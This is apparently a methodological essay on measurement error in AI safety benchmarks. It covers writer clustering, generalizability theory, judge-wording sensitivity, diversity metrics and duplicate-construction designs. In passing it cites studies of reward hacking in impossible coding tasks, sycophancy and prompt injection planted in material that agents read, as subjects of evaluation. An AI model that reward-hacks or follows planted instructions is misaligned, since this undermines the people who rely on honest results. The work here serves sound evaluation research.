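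Adding items from the same writers hardly helps. If the five writers produced 2,000 items instead of 1,000, the equivalent number would rise from 91 to 95. It can never exceed 100, the number of writers divided by r.

A test is equivalent to fewer independent items when some writers contribute more than others. In that case, n in the formula becomes the sum of the squares of each writer's item count, divided by the total number of items. If 100 people write 1,000 items but five of them write 800, the test is equivalent to about 136 independent items, compared with 690 when everyone contributes equally.

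By the same formula, AILuminate's 12,000 prompts, which came from three suppliers, would be worth about 60 independent ones if r between suppliers were 0.05, and about 570 if it were 0.005. The true r could be lower than 0.005, because each supplier can employ many people and all three worked from one brief. Estimating r would take results broken down by supplier.

These figures apply to one model's score. For a comparison of two models on the same items, r is calculated from the item-by-item differences between their scores, and only the interaction between writer and model contributes to its numerator. If there were no interaction, even one writer's items could give a fair comparison, although the level of both scores would remain uncertain.

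Scores can cluster by topic just as they can by writer. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.5 audited versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained on differently edited data. Each version went through 1,500 audits, 100 for each of 15 kinds of failure. The versions' average scores for concerning behaviour ranged only from 2.82 to 3.04 on a ten-point scale. The paper warns that its plotted error bars treat the 1,500 audits as independent, although scores cluster by kind of failure. If the correlation r between scores for the same kind of failure were 0.05, the 1,500 audits would give about as precise an average as 250 independent ones.

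### Clustered standard errors

Instead of assuming a value for r, testers can use clustered standard errors, which estimate the uncertainty from the differences between writers. If every writer contributes the same number of items, the calculation is short:

1. Find the model's failure rate on each writer's items.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of those rates.
3. Divide it by the square root of the number of writers.

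Suppose a model's failure rates on items from five writers are 2%, 6%, 8%, 14% and 20%. The average is 10% and the standard deviation is 7.1 points, so the standard error is 7.1 / √5 = 3.2 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.2 points, the same as in the table above.

That margin is too narrow because it is based on only five writers' failure rates. The factor of 1.96 is correct when the standard error is known precisely. With five writers, the usual correction is to use 2.78 instead, from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which widens the margin to 8.8 points. Even this correction assumes that writers' failure rates follow a bell curve, which is doubtful if most writers find nothing and an occasional one finds a serious weakness.

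The standard error is itself a rough estimate. With five writers, under the same bell-curve assumption, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With 100 writers, the range narrows to 0.88 to 1.16 times. In the example, leaving out the writer who found the most failures (a 20% failure rate) would lower the model's score to 7.5% and the standard error to 2.5 points, which would make the test look more precise.

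If all the test items come from one writer, we can't measure how much scores vary between writers. For example, when Anthropic used Bloom to compare 16 models, the error bars showed only the standard deviation across three repetitions with the same writer and judge. A different writer could produce results well outside those error bars.

The choice of cluster also affects the margin of error. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which tested six models on 2,617 items, clusters its errors by item because every model answers the same item several times. In its main comparison, a program that splits each task into parts lowered safety scores by 7.3 points relative to direct prompting. The interval was 6.4 to 8.1 points when clustered by item and 6.3 to 8.3 points when all the responses were treated as independent. Clustering narrowed the interval slightly because each item appeared on both sides of the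 comparison, so its difficulty cancelled. However, clustering by item doesn't account for items that share a writer.

### Projecting the reliability of other designs

Generalizability theory extends this approach to several sources of variation at once. Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for educational tests, where a student's mark may depend on the questions and the examiner as well as on ability. Researchers estimate the variance component of each source, then use these to project how reliable a test would be with different numbers of questions, examiners or, in this case, writers.

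For a comparison of models on the same items, the coefficient is

G = σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MW) / number of writers + σ²(e) / number of items]

Here σ² is the variance of each term in the sum. G is close to 1 if the models' scores differ mainly because the models themselves differ, and close to 0 if the differences come mainly from the interaction and chance. Researchers often treat 0.8 as the minimum for a reliable test.

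The table applies the formula to made-up components. Models typically differ from the average by 5 points, the interaction is typically 4 points, and the residual for a single item is 24.5 points. The residual is large because a model can only pass or fail an item. The last column shows how far apart two models' scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be due to the interaction and chance.

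| Design | G | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 writer, 1,000 items | 0.60 | 11.3 points |
| 5 writers, 100 items in total | 0.73 | 8.4 points |
| 5 writers, 1,000 items in total | 0.87 | 5.4 points |
| 20 writers, 1,000 items in total | 0.95 | 3.3 points |

With these components, 100 items by five writers rank models more reliably than 1,000 items by one. G can't exceed 25 / (25 + 16) = 0.61 with a single writer, because adding items doesn't reduce the interaction variance of 16.

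*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this kind of ceiling for judges, using 350,000 judgments of AI systems' answers made by nine language models. On MT-Bench, a test of general chat ability, the coefficient for a single judge could not exceed 0.60, however many items the test had. The ceiling rose to 0.80 when the calculation included only the six current judges. It reached 0.99 when judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each answer separately.

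The same algebra applies to writers and judges, but the numbers may be quite different. Anand's results show that the size of an interaction depends on which judges take part and how they work, so a component estimated with one group of writers might not apply to another.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

Estimating the components requires a table with every model's score under every condition. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* includes such a table, with the harmful-response rates of six models under 12 versions of the judge's instructions, all based on the same responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench.

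To separate the effects, one takes each model's average and each version's average, predicts every cell of the table from the two, and treats what is left over as the interaction. The published rates give these results:

| Source | Typical size | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 8.8 points | 72% |
| Version of the instructions | 4.0 points | 15% |
| Interaction and chance | 3.6 points | 12% |

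Comparing two models under the same instructions cancels the 4.0 points but not the 3.6 points. G is about 0.85 with one version of the instructions, and averaging over three would raise it to about 0.95. Both figures are high partly because the six models differ widely in safety, with average rates from under 2% to 26%.

The largest effect on a single model was far bigger than these typical sizes. DeepSeek V3's rate varied by 24.2 points across the 12 versions, while GPT-4.1's varied by 2.1, and the average range was 13.4. Most of this variation came from superficial changes. Wording alone moved DeepSeek V3's rate by 20.1 points among versions with the same structure and the same description of the judge's role.

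The rankings were much steadier than the scores. Kendall's tau between rankings from different versions averaged 0.89, and DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under all 12 versions. Models with similar scores changed places, though. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rates of 7.9% and 5.8% under one version, and 15.0% and 16.8% under another.

Rewording the instructions doesn't always have such a large effect. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* analyzed AILuminate and found that the wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance. A further 12.4% came from the same wording affecting judges differently. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions was projected to cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

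That analysis has no term for the writer, so any differences between AILuminate's suppliers are counted in the 20.8% that it attributes to items. If the data identified the suppliers, the same software could estimate a separate component for them.

### Reliability across whole benchmarks

*Safety Under Scaffolding* applied generalizability theory to the safety scores of five models on four benchmarks. The benchmarks test bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model ran directly and inside each of three scaffolds, which are programs that structure how a model works on a task.

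The coefficient for an overall safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 58.8% of the random variance. By calculation from the published figures, a model's overall safety typically differs from the average by 2.6 points, while its interaction with a benchmark typically shifts its score by about 8 points. A model's position therefore depends much more on the benchmark than on its general level of safety.

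The 58.8% seems to leave out the overall difficulty of each benchmark, which affects every model. In a separate breakdown of individual responses that does include it, the benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance, the model 1.5% and their interaction 1.9%, while 77.6% remained unexplained. Percentages of variance from different analyses can't be compared until it is clear what total each is based on.

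With 12 benchmarks and eight ways of running the models, the projected coefficient is 0.51, still below 0.8. But the interval is so wide that the overall score could be useless or very reliable, mainly because five models give only a rough estimate of how much models differ in general. Anand found the same weakness in his much larger study and recommends replacing the coefficient with the smallest detectable difference, which doesn't depend on how much the models vary.

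The estimate also changes with small decisions about the data. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.37 with a method that can include the sixth model. An earlier account by the same researcher, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported 0.000 and concluded that no overall safety score had any reliability. The later version excluded about 2,000 sycophancy results because an older Gemini model had produced them by mistake, and this raised the coefficient to 0.25.

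These results don't measure the size of a writer effect. Academic researchers wrote the bias items and a language model at Anthropic wrote the sycophancy items, but the two sets also measure different things. The 58.8% isn't an upper limit on the writer effect either, because two people's items for the same construct could disagree more than these benchmarks do, and differences in construct could partly offset differences between writers.

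### Studies that cross writers with models

A direct estimate would require a study in which several identified writers write items from the same specification for one safety construct, and several current models answer every item. No such study with human writers seems to exist, although the literature is scattered and one could easily have been described in different terms. A few studies report results for each writer, but the writers are language models and each study lacks some part of this design.

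*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the largest such study, tested whether models apply the rules of a role-playing game when a player tries to talk them out of it. For example, a player might argue that a wall is easy to climb because its bricks have rough edges, and the model should still require a dice roll. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote 1,792 items to the same specification. Experienced players checked the items, and 22 models answered all of them.

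The models failed 17.0% of Gemini's items on average and 2.1% of GPT-5.4's, with Claude's in between. That spread corresponds to an r of roughly 0.07 to 0.09, so the 0.05 assumed earlier is not unreasonably high. The typical difference between writers is also about twice the 4.0 points between versions of a judge's instructions. However, three writers are too few for a precise estimate, and the tasks have little in common.

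Much of the gap comes from the situations the writers invented. When the player stated an action without arguing, the tested models wrongly waived the roll in 6.7% of Gemini's items and 0.3% of GPT-5.4's. Claude's arguments were by far the longest, about twice as long as GPT-5.4's, but they were less effective than Gemini's.

Chen and colleagues also looked for self-bias. Gemini's items were the hardest for every family, so the fact that Google's models failed 14.9% of them and 3.5% of the others doesn't by itself show a special weakness on their own family's writing. They therefore calculated how often each family should fail given the difficulty of the items and the family's general performance. OpenAI's and Google's models failed their own family's items 1.11 times as often as expected, and Anthropic's models failed theirs 0.88 times as often.

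In this experiment, the writer had a large effect on scores overall, but whether the writer and model came from the same company made little difference. The calculation groups models by family, so individual models could still react differently to the three writers. A failure here is a mistake about game rules, which Chen and colleagues explicitly distinguish from a safety violation.

Choi and Kwon (2026) studied a safety construct in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*. They gave models dilemmas with four possible actions, then added an update that made the originally safe action harmful. In one case, software is encrypting the files on a server, so waiting for instructions does damage and the model should step in. They measured how often models that first chose the safe action stuck with it after the update. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the updates for the main study, and GPT-5.4 mini wrote a second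 set for 51 of the dilemmas.

| Model | Updates by Gemini 3 Flash | Updates by GPT-5.4 mini | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 50.0% | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 25.0% | +2.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 17.8% | 24.4% | +6.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% | 26.7% | +11.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst with both writers, by at least 23 points. The order of the other three changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from best to second worst. This could be self-bias, because the model did better on updates written by another Gemini model. But its score changed by only 11.1 points, or five dilemmas (12 failures out of 45 instead of 7), which could easily happen by chance. The results are enough to show that the writer did not cause Claude's large gap, but not to rank the other three under either writer.

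It probably also understates how much writers matter, because GPT-5.4 mini rewrote only the updates, which are a few sentences long, and followed the same instructions as Gemini 3 Flash. The dilemmas and the four possible actions stayed the same.

Writers have more freedom in an automated audit, where they also invent the setting. *Audit tools of the trade* tested for reward hacking by having auditors set coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. With Grok 4.5 as the auditor and no extra material, the two targets averaged 4.8 and 3.9 out of 10. With GPT-5.6 Sol, both stayed close to the minimum of 1. A tester who used only GPT-5.6 Sol would have found almost no cheating and no difference between the targets.

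The material given to the auditor affected scores as much as the choice of auditor did. When researchers supplied records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, scores rose for all four combinations of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. A summary of that benchmark without the records produced most of the increase. A writer's effect measured with one set of materials may therefore not hold with another, even if the writer is the same model.

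The study has only four combinations and about 20 conversations for each, which is too few to estimate an interaction reliably. It is also missing some data, which would be less likely with human writers. In the tests of harmful compliance, a safety filter blocked GPT-5.6 Sol's work as an auditor in two of the three conditions, so the analysis of that behaviour relies on Grok 4.5 alone.

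## Measuring the diversity of a test set

Testers can usually compute a diversity metric from the text of the items alone, before they run any model, which they can't do with an estimate of variance components. A low value indicates that the items repeat one another, but a high value is harder to interpret because items can differ in wording, topic or aim, and a single number can't distinguish among these.

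### What the metrics take in and return

| Kind of metric | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | The text of the items | How often words and phrases recur |
| Embedding distance | A vector for each item | How far apart the items are in meaning |
| Near-duplicate count | The same vectors and a similarity threshold | The share of items with no close match |
| Taxonomy coverage | A list of harms and a label for each item | The share of the list that the items reach |

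The simplest word-overlap metric, distinct n-grams, divides the number of different runs of n words by the total number of runs. "How do I pick a lock" and "How do I pick a safe" together contain ten two-word runs, six of which are different, so the result is 0.6.

Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how much of a text's wording also appears in a reference text. For each item, the rest of the test serves as the reference:

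Self-BLEU = (1 / number of items) × Σ BLEU(item, all other items)

A low value means the items share little wording. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) reports that the metric is impractical for large collections because its computing time grows with the square of the number of items.

The compression ratio is the size of the text divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. Repeated phrases compress well, so a high ratio indicates repetition. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends reporting this ratio with self-BLEU and a count of repeated long phrases, because the three measures overlap little.

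Length distorts many of these metrics. In the same study, full news articles had a compression ratio of 2.62, compared with 2.37 for their first three sentences, although the same journalists wrote both. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found median prompt lengths of 55 to 136 characters in three safety tests and over 700 in two others. A writer who prefers long scenarios may therefore look more repetitive than one who asks short questions, unless testers compare samples of equal length.

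The second kind of metric uses embeddings, the vectors that a language model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) averages the distance over all pairs of items. The Chamfer distance instead averages each item's distance to its nearest neighbour.

Near-duplicate counts depend heavily on the threshold, as Golchin and Wetter's figures for AdvBench show, so a count means little without it.

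The simplest measure of taxonomy coverage is the share of categories with at least one item. AILuminate has full coverage by this measure by design, because it sets a quota of 1,000 prompts per category. *AutoPI* (2026), which studies instructions planted in material that AI agents read, counts a category only if an attack in it succeeds. Success rates can hide differences in coverage. Of three defences, PI-Guard lowered the attack success rate most but removed 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 18.8% for another defence.

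### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed an idea from ecology, where researchers describe a habitat by its effective number of species. The Vendi score is the effective number of different items in a set. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for unrelated ones.
2. Enter the similarity of every pair of items in a matrix K, with one row and one column for each of the n items.
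3. Divide every entry by n.
4. Find the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result. Each one measures how much of the set lies along one independent direction of variation.
5. Compute the entropy of the eigenvalues and exponentiate it.

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where 0 ln 0 counts as 0

With a suitable similarity function, the eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so we can treat them like the proportions of different species in a habitat.

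The smallest useful case has four items that form two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs. This is K:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Item 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by four turns each 1 into 0.25. Each pair then forms a two-by-two block of 0.25s, whose eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0. The full matrix therefore has eigenvalues 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their entropy is ln 2, so the score is exp(ln 2) = 2, which is the number of different items among the four in the test.

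The next table compares the metrics on four such sets, with distance defined as 1 minus similarity.

| Four items | Average distance | Distance to nearest item | No near-duplicate | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| Three identical, one different | 0.50 | 0.25 | 25% | 1.75 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.67 | 0 | 0% | 2 |
| All different | 1 | 1 | 100% | 4 |

The distance to the nearest item and the near-duplicate count are the same for two identical pairs as for four copies of one item. Average distance differs between these cases, but it levels off in larger sets. It is about 0.9 for ten equally large groups of identical items and about 0.95 for twenty, while the Vendi score doubles from 10 to 20.

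*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting to the Vendi Score, called the order, that controls how much rare items count. Suppose a test contains 90 copies of one request and 10 of another. The ordinary Vendi Score is 1.38. At order 0.1 it is 1.90, close to the number of distinct requests, and at infinite order it is 1.11, because the first request dominates. The paper recommends orders of 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

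The score can also show how much writers overlap. If two writers contribute the same number of items and each writer's set scores 10, the combined test scores 20 when no item in one set resembles any item in the other, and 10 when the sets are identical. If adding a third writer barely changes the score, that writer's items mostly repeat existing material.

The Vendi score doesn't reflect whether the items make sense or measure the construct. A collection of unrelated harmless questions could score very well, so Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a measure of quality.

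### Volume and evenness

A 2024 paper comparing Anthropic's human-written and model-written questions proposed two further metrics, both based on embeddings, to check whether generating more questions was adding coverage.

Normalized Volume Ratio measures how widely the items spread. For each dimension of the embedding, it takes the distance between the lowest and highest values. Multiplying these distances gives the volume of the smallest box that holds every item. The metric compares this volume, on a logarithmic scale, with that of a box with sides of length 2, and rescales the result so that 0 means tightly packed and 1 means fully spread out.

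Only the extreme items affect the size of the box. A test with two unusual requests and 998 copies of another request gets the same value as a test with the same two unusual requests and 998 items spread across the space between them.

Embedding Diversity Entropy measures how evenly the items vary in different directions. It subtracts the average embedding from every item, computes the covariance matrix of the result, and converts the matrix's eigenvalues to shares p₁ to p_d that add up to 1:

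Embedding Diversity Entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln d

Here d is the number of dimensions. The value is 0 if all the variation lies along one line and 1 if it is equal in every direction. The formula resembles the Vendi score but can give a very different result. For example, two pairs of identical items vary only along the line between the pairs, so their Embedding Diversity Entropy is 0. The metric also ignores the overall size of the differences. If every item moved nine tenths of the way towards the average, each direction's share of the variation would stay the same.

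The researchers applied both metrics to their newly generated questions and to equal-sized samples of Anthropic's older ones. On average, the volume ratio was 2.9% higher for the new questions and the entropy was 1% lower, with most entropy values near 0.65. They called the metrics a first attempt and advised caution. The comparison doesn't show whether a test with higher values would give different safety scores.

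### Telling the writers apart

These metrics treat a test as a single pile of items. To find out whether the writers differ from one another, testers can measure writer separability:

1. Take the same number of items from each writer.
2. Convert the items to embeddings or word counts.
3. Train a classifier on some of the items to name the writer.
4. Test it on the rest and compare its accuracy with chance, which is 1 divided by the number of writers.

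High accuracy means the writers differ in style or topics. Repeating the procedure on items about a single topic helps show which, since any remaining accuracy must come mostly from style.

The classifier in the 2024 study separated human-written from model-written power-seeking questions almost perfectly, although the researchers found them hard to tell apart by reading. They used a language model to generate possible differences between the two groups, which included formality, readability, real-world context and a focus on topics such as politics.

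The classifier's 70% accuracy on the rewritten questions may not be above chance. The new sets had about 180 questions per category and the human-written ones about 500. If the researchers used all of these questions, a classifier that always answered "human" would be right about 73% of the time. Using equal numbers from each writer, as in step 1, would remove this doubt.

Even if a classifier can accurately identify who wrote each test item, the writers' items may not produce different scores. A writer who starts every request with "Kindly" is easy to recognise, but the word may not affect any model's response. Two writers with indistinguishable styles could still differ in how hard their requests are to refuse. High classifier accuracy is a reason to compare failure rates by writer, since only that comparison can show whether the differences between writers affect scores.

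Xu and colleagues measured something similar without a classifier. They scored the similarity between texts from 0 to 100, based on the overlap of short runs of letters. For each text that a model wrote, they found the five most similar texts by the same model and the five most similar by another. GPT-4.1's Bemba texts averaged 37.8 against one another and no more than 36.0 against other models' texts. They used this measure to select the more varied texts that reduced self-bias.

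### Diversity and new failures

If diversity metrics are useful, a diverse test should reveal more failures than a random one of the same size. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, tested this on 46 tasks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and review classification. For each task, they repeatedly drew random candidates from a pool of inputs and ran the one least like the inputs already chosen.

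Each method received a score from 0 to 100 for how early it found the inputs that the model got wrong, with random order scoring about 50. The best version of the paper's method measured distance by compression, treating two texts as similar if compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. This version raised the average score by 7.24%, or about 3.6 points.

Results varied widely around that average. On a task about following directions, the score rose from 48.3 to 82.6, but on 17 of the 46 tasks the method did worse than random selection. Using distances between sentence embeddings gave no significant improvement overall. On an object-counting task, the score with these distances was 26.1, compared with 50.6 for random order. The descriptions in such a task may differ in meaning without differing in difficulty.

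Yoon and colleagues also tried measuring distance only from inputs that the model had handled correctly, so that the method no longer avoided known failures. This improved the compression-based version on 32 tasks, though by less than 1% on average. Once a test has found a weakness, testing similar inputs can be as productive as testing very different ones.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested whether the text of prompts from AIR-Bench, a safety test, could predict failures that a short test misses. The model Gemma 3n gave no unsafe response to 5,610 prompts in five attempts each, but it gave an unsafe response to 214 of them in up to 150 attempts.

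A statistical model ranked the prompts by risk, using their embeddings and other text features. The riskiest tenth contained 40 of the 214 hidden failures, 1.87 times the average rate. A prompt's position among the embeddings therefore helps somewhat to predict whether a model will fail on it, but most hidden failures were outside the riskiest tenth.

The same experiment shows that counting failing prompts is an unreliable way to measure diversity. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554 when attempts per prompt rose from 5 to 150, while the share of unsafe responses stayed at about 7.5%. Comparing two writers' items therefore requires the same number of attempts per item, or the set with more attempts will seem to reveal more weaknesses.

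### Diversity and stable results

To make testing cheaper, researchers have studied whether a small, varied selection of items gives the same results as the full collection. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) selected 70 to 200 prompts from a pool of 61,498, which came from 35 tests of abilities such as coding and mathematics. They compared 18 models' scores on the selection with their scores on the whole pool.

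Their preferred method, facility location, looks for a selection in which every prompt in the pool has a close representative:

f(selection) = Σ over all prompts of the similarity to the closest selected prompt

Other methods select prompts only for how spread out they are. One of them, k-center, repeatedly adds the prompt farthest from those already selected. The table gives the average error in the models' scores for each type of ability, as a percentage of the true score.

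| Method | 80 prompts | 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 14.1 | 11.3 |
| Random selection | 21.3 | 17.4 |
| k-center, text embeddings | 29.0 | 15.0 |
| Determinantal point process, cosine similarity | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Hardest prompts | 69.2 | 68.4 |

The fourth method, which favours embeddings that point in many different directions, was far worse than random selection. Yao and colleagues suggest that such methods draw too heavily on a single test. K-center was worse than random with 80 prompts and slightly better with 200. A method that keeps choosing the oddest remaining prompt may select prompts that represent very little of the pool.

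Unlike the other methods, facility location treated prompts from different tests as having no similarity, which kept it from concentrating on one test. Even without this advantage, it beat random selection. Choosing items that represent the whole pool seems to preserve scores better than maximising the differences between items.

The benefit of choosing a varied selection also depends on the subject. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) selected whole datasets instead of prompts. Varied selections preserved the ranking of models better than random ones for language tasks and time series, but not reliably for recommender systems.

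Rankings can be stable without much diversity. *Consistent and Distinctive* (Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues, 2026) shortened four tests and compared the rankings of 66 models before and after, finding an average correlation of about 0.97. The paper describes its selections as maximally diverse, but its written definition allows two prompts to be selected together only if they are closer than a threshold. If the software follows that definition, the selections favoured similar prompts, yet the rankings hardly changed. The models' scores covered a wide range, from 17% to 90% on one test, so even a narrow selection could probably have put most of them in the right order.

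All these studies compare a selection with the pool it came from, so a selection that represents the pool faithfully also reproduces its gaps. *Benchmark^2* (2026) measures stability in a similar way. It draws 100 random samples of a test's items, ranks the models on each, and averages Kendall's tau over all pairs of rankings. This leaves out differences between writers, so a more relevant check would be to draw writers at random and include all of each writer's items.

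*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* includes a metric that is closer to what testers want to know. It represents each item by the list of models that answer it correctly, so two items count as different if different models get them wrong. In a safety test, the list would show which models respond unsafely. But the metric requires results from many models. When Yao and colleagues used different groups of their 18 models to calculate the similarities between items, the correlation between the results ranged from 0.30 to 0.92, depending on the test.

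### Rewordings and shared blind spots

A test set can look diverse because its writers worded the same request in many ways. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowdworkers to write sets of replies that either made different points or repeated one point in different words. Human raters could clearly tell the two kinds of set apart, but a metric based on distinct n-grams could not.

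Metrics based on embeddings can measure diversity better than metrics based on word overlap. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compared four varied sentences about a couple and their dog with four near-paraphrases. Self-BLEU, a word-overlap metric reversed here so that higher means more diverse, gave the paraphrases 0.59 and the varied sentences 0.49. A Vendi score based on embeddings correctly rated the varied sentences higher, at 2.7 against 1.9. Word-based metrics also gave high diversity scores to sentences with randomly shuffled words.

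But rewording the same harmful aim can also raise the Vendi score. Suppose 100 items share one aim and every pair has a similarity of 0.8. One eigenvalue is 0.802 and the other 99 are 0.002 each, which gives a score of 4.1, as if the test covered about four unrelated aims. If the writers disguise the aim more thoroughly with role-plays and invented settings, and similarity falls to 0.5, the score rises to 19.

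Such rewordings are useful because a model's response can depend on them, but they mislead readers who treat the score as a count of the harms tested. A tester could summarise each item's aim in a sentence, compute the score on those summaries, and report it beside the score for the full text.

The second failure is that comparing items with one another can't reveal a harm that every writer left out. If 50 writers from similar backgrounds all think of the same six kinds of harm, the test's Vendi score may be about 6 whether six kinds exist or sixty. A taxonomy helps only if it includes the missing harms, and the students in Rastogi and colleagues' study reported some harms that fitted none of the form's categories.

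Comparing several tests doesn't solve this if their writers share a point of view. Bennion and colleagues sorted prompts from five safety tests by their embeddings and found six clusters. One test concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm, so the clusters show what each test covers less than the others do, but not what all five lack. Bennion and colleagues acknowledge that the tests contain implicit Western views of harm and that their own backgrounds are mostly in technology. They also had GPT-4 name the clusters from an existing list of harms, and it never used the option "Other".

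Language models from different companies may also share blind spots. Tieman (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models and estimated how much the processes that produce their outputs differ. Pairs whose processes differed more were less likely to fail on the same questions, even after Tieman accounted for ability and for similarity in the meaning of their outputs. The association was weak (rank correlation −0.216) but had the same direction on all ten groups of tests. Tieman studied how models answer questions, but if the same holds for writing them, two generators could produce test items that look quite different and still omit the same harms.

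## Building a safety test with several independent writers

Diversity metrics describe the items in a test, but they can't show whether another team's test would have produced the same scores. In 1971 the psychologist Lee Cronbach proposed the duplicate-construction experiment to check this directly. Two equally competent teams work separately to build complete tests from the same specification, and the same people take both. If the specification settles everything that affects the scores, each person's two scores will differ only by chance.

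In *The Meaning of Content Validity*, Fitzpatrick treats this result as the ideal for any well-defined test. Experts can judge whether the items look representative of the subject, but Fitzpatrick advises confirming that judgment with scores.

The experiment is easier to run on AI models than on people, who get tired or learn from the first test. A model that starts a new conversation for each item remembers nothing from the earlier ones. In an invented example, four models each answer 1,000 items from each team. The table shows how many items each model fails.

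| Model | Team 1's test | Team 2's test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 9% | +5 |
| B | 8% | 13% | +5 |
| C | 12% | 15% | +3 |
| D | 16% | 11% | −5 |

Team 2's test is 2 points harder on average. A uniform 2-point drop would leave the ranking unchanged, but Model D moves from last place to second. The differences between each model's two scores have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and chance would produce at most about 1.4. Each difference includes an interaction with both teams, so the model-by-writer variance is half of what remains after subtracting the chance variance, or (22.7 − 1.9) / 2 ≈ 10.4. Its square root is 3.2, so a team's choices typically shift a model's score by about 3 points relative to the others. This is a rough estimate because it is based on only four models.

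### Fifteen teams and five research questions

Psychologists have run a larger experiment of this kind on their own methods. Landy, Jia and colleagues (*Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, 2020) asked 15 research teams to design studies on five questions about moral judgment, negotiation and implicit cognition. Up to 13 teams worked on each question. No team saw the others' designs or knew the original researchers' methods or results.

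More than 15,000 people took part, in two separate samples. Each person was randomly assigned one version of each study, so if results differ between versions by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the designs.

Landy and colleagues found that results varied widely between teams. Even on the question where the teams agreed best, the estimated effects ranged from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations (d). On four of the five questions, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Each of the five hypotheses had initial support from one unpublished study, but the combined evidence from all the designs supported only two.

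Almost none of the variation came from the teams' skill at designing materials. No team got consistently larger effects than the others, so a team's result on one question did little to predict its result on another. If the same is true of people who write safety tests, a tester can't measure a writer's influence once and subtract it from all of that writer's results.

That part of the finding may not carry over to safety tests, because red-teaming contests show that attackers differ in skill. The psychologists also designed whole studies, which gave them more freedom than a supplier has when writing prompts to a detailed brief, so the spread in safety scores could be much smaller.

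Other scientists read the materials and predicted the results, and their predictions correlated with the actual effects, even among different versions of the same study. Experienced reviewers might therefore be able to predict, before anyone runs a model, that two teams' items will give different scores.

### Nested and crossed designs

Landy and colleagues could separate the effect of the team from the effect of the research question because teams worked on more than one question. A design is crossed when every writer covers every topic, and nested when each writer covers only one. Many organisations would find a nested design more natural, since a fraud specialist can write about fraud and a clinician about self-harm.

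The table shows invented failure rates for one model if two writers both cover two topics.

| | Fraud | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Writer 1 | 4% | 10% |
| Writer 2 | 12% | 18% |

The model does 6 points worse on self-harm than on fraud, whoever wrote the items, and 8 points worse on writer 2's items than on writer 1's. In a nested design, where each writer covers only one topic, testers would see only two of the four writer-topic scores and would get the 6-point gap wrong. If writer 1 covers self-harm and writer 2 covers fraud, the model appears to do 2 points worse on fraud. If they swap topics, it appears to do 14 points worse on self-harm.

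Hiring several writers for each topic improves a nested design because their differences partly average out. But the design still can't show whether a writer whose fraud items are hard would also write hard items about self-harm.

Full crossing isn't always possible, since few people can write competently about both election law and nerve agents. A partial version links the topics in a chain. With four teams and four topics, team 1 covers topics A and B, team 2 covers B and C, team 3 covers C and D, and team 4 covers D and A. Each topic then has two teams writing for it. This gives eight average scores from which to estimate seven quantities: an overall level, three differences between topics and three between teams. That leaves only one piece of information to check whether the effects of team and topic add up. Landy and colleagues' results suggest that they often won't, so a chain is a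 poor substitute when full crossing is feasible.

### AILuminate's three suppliers

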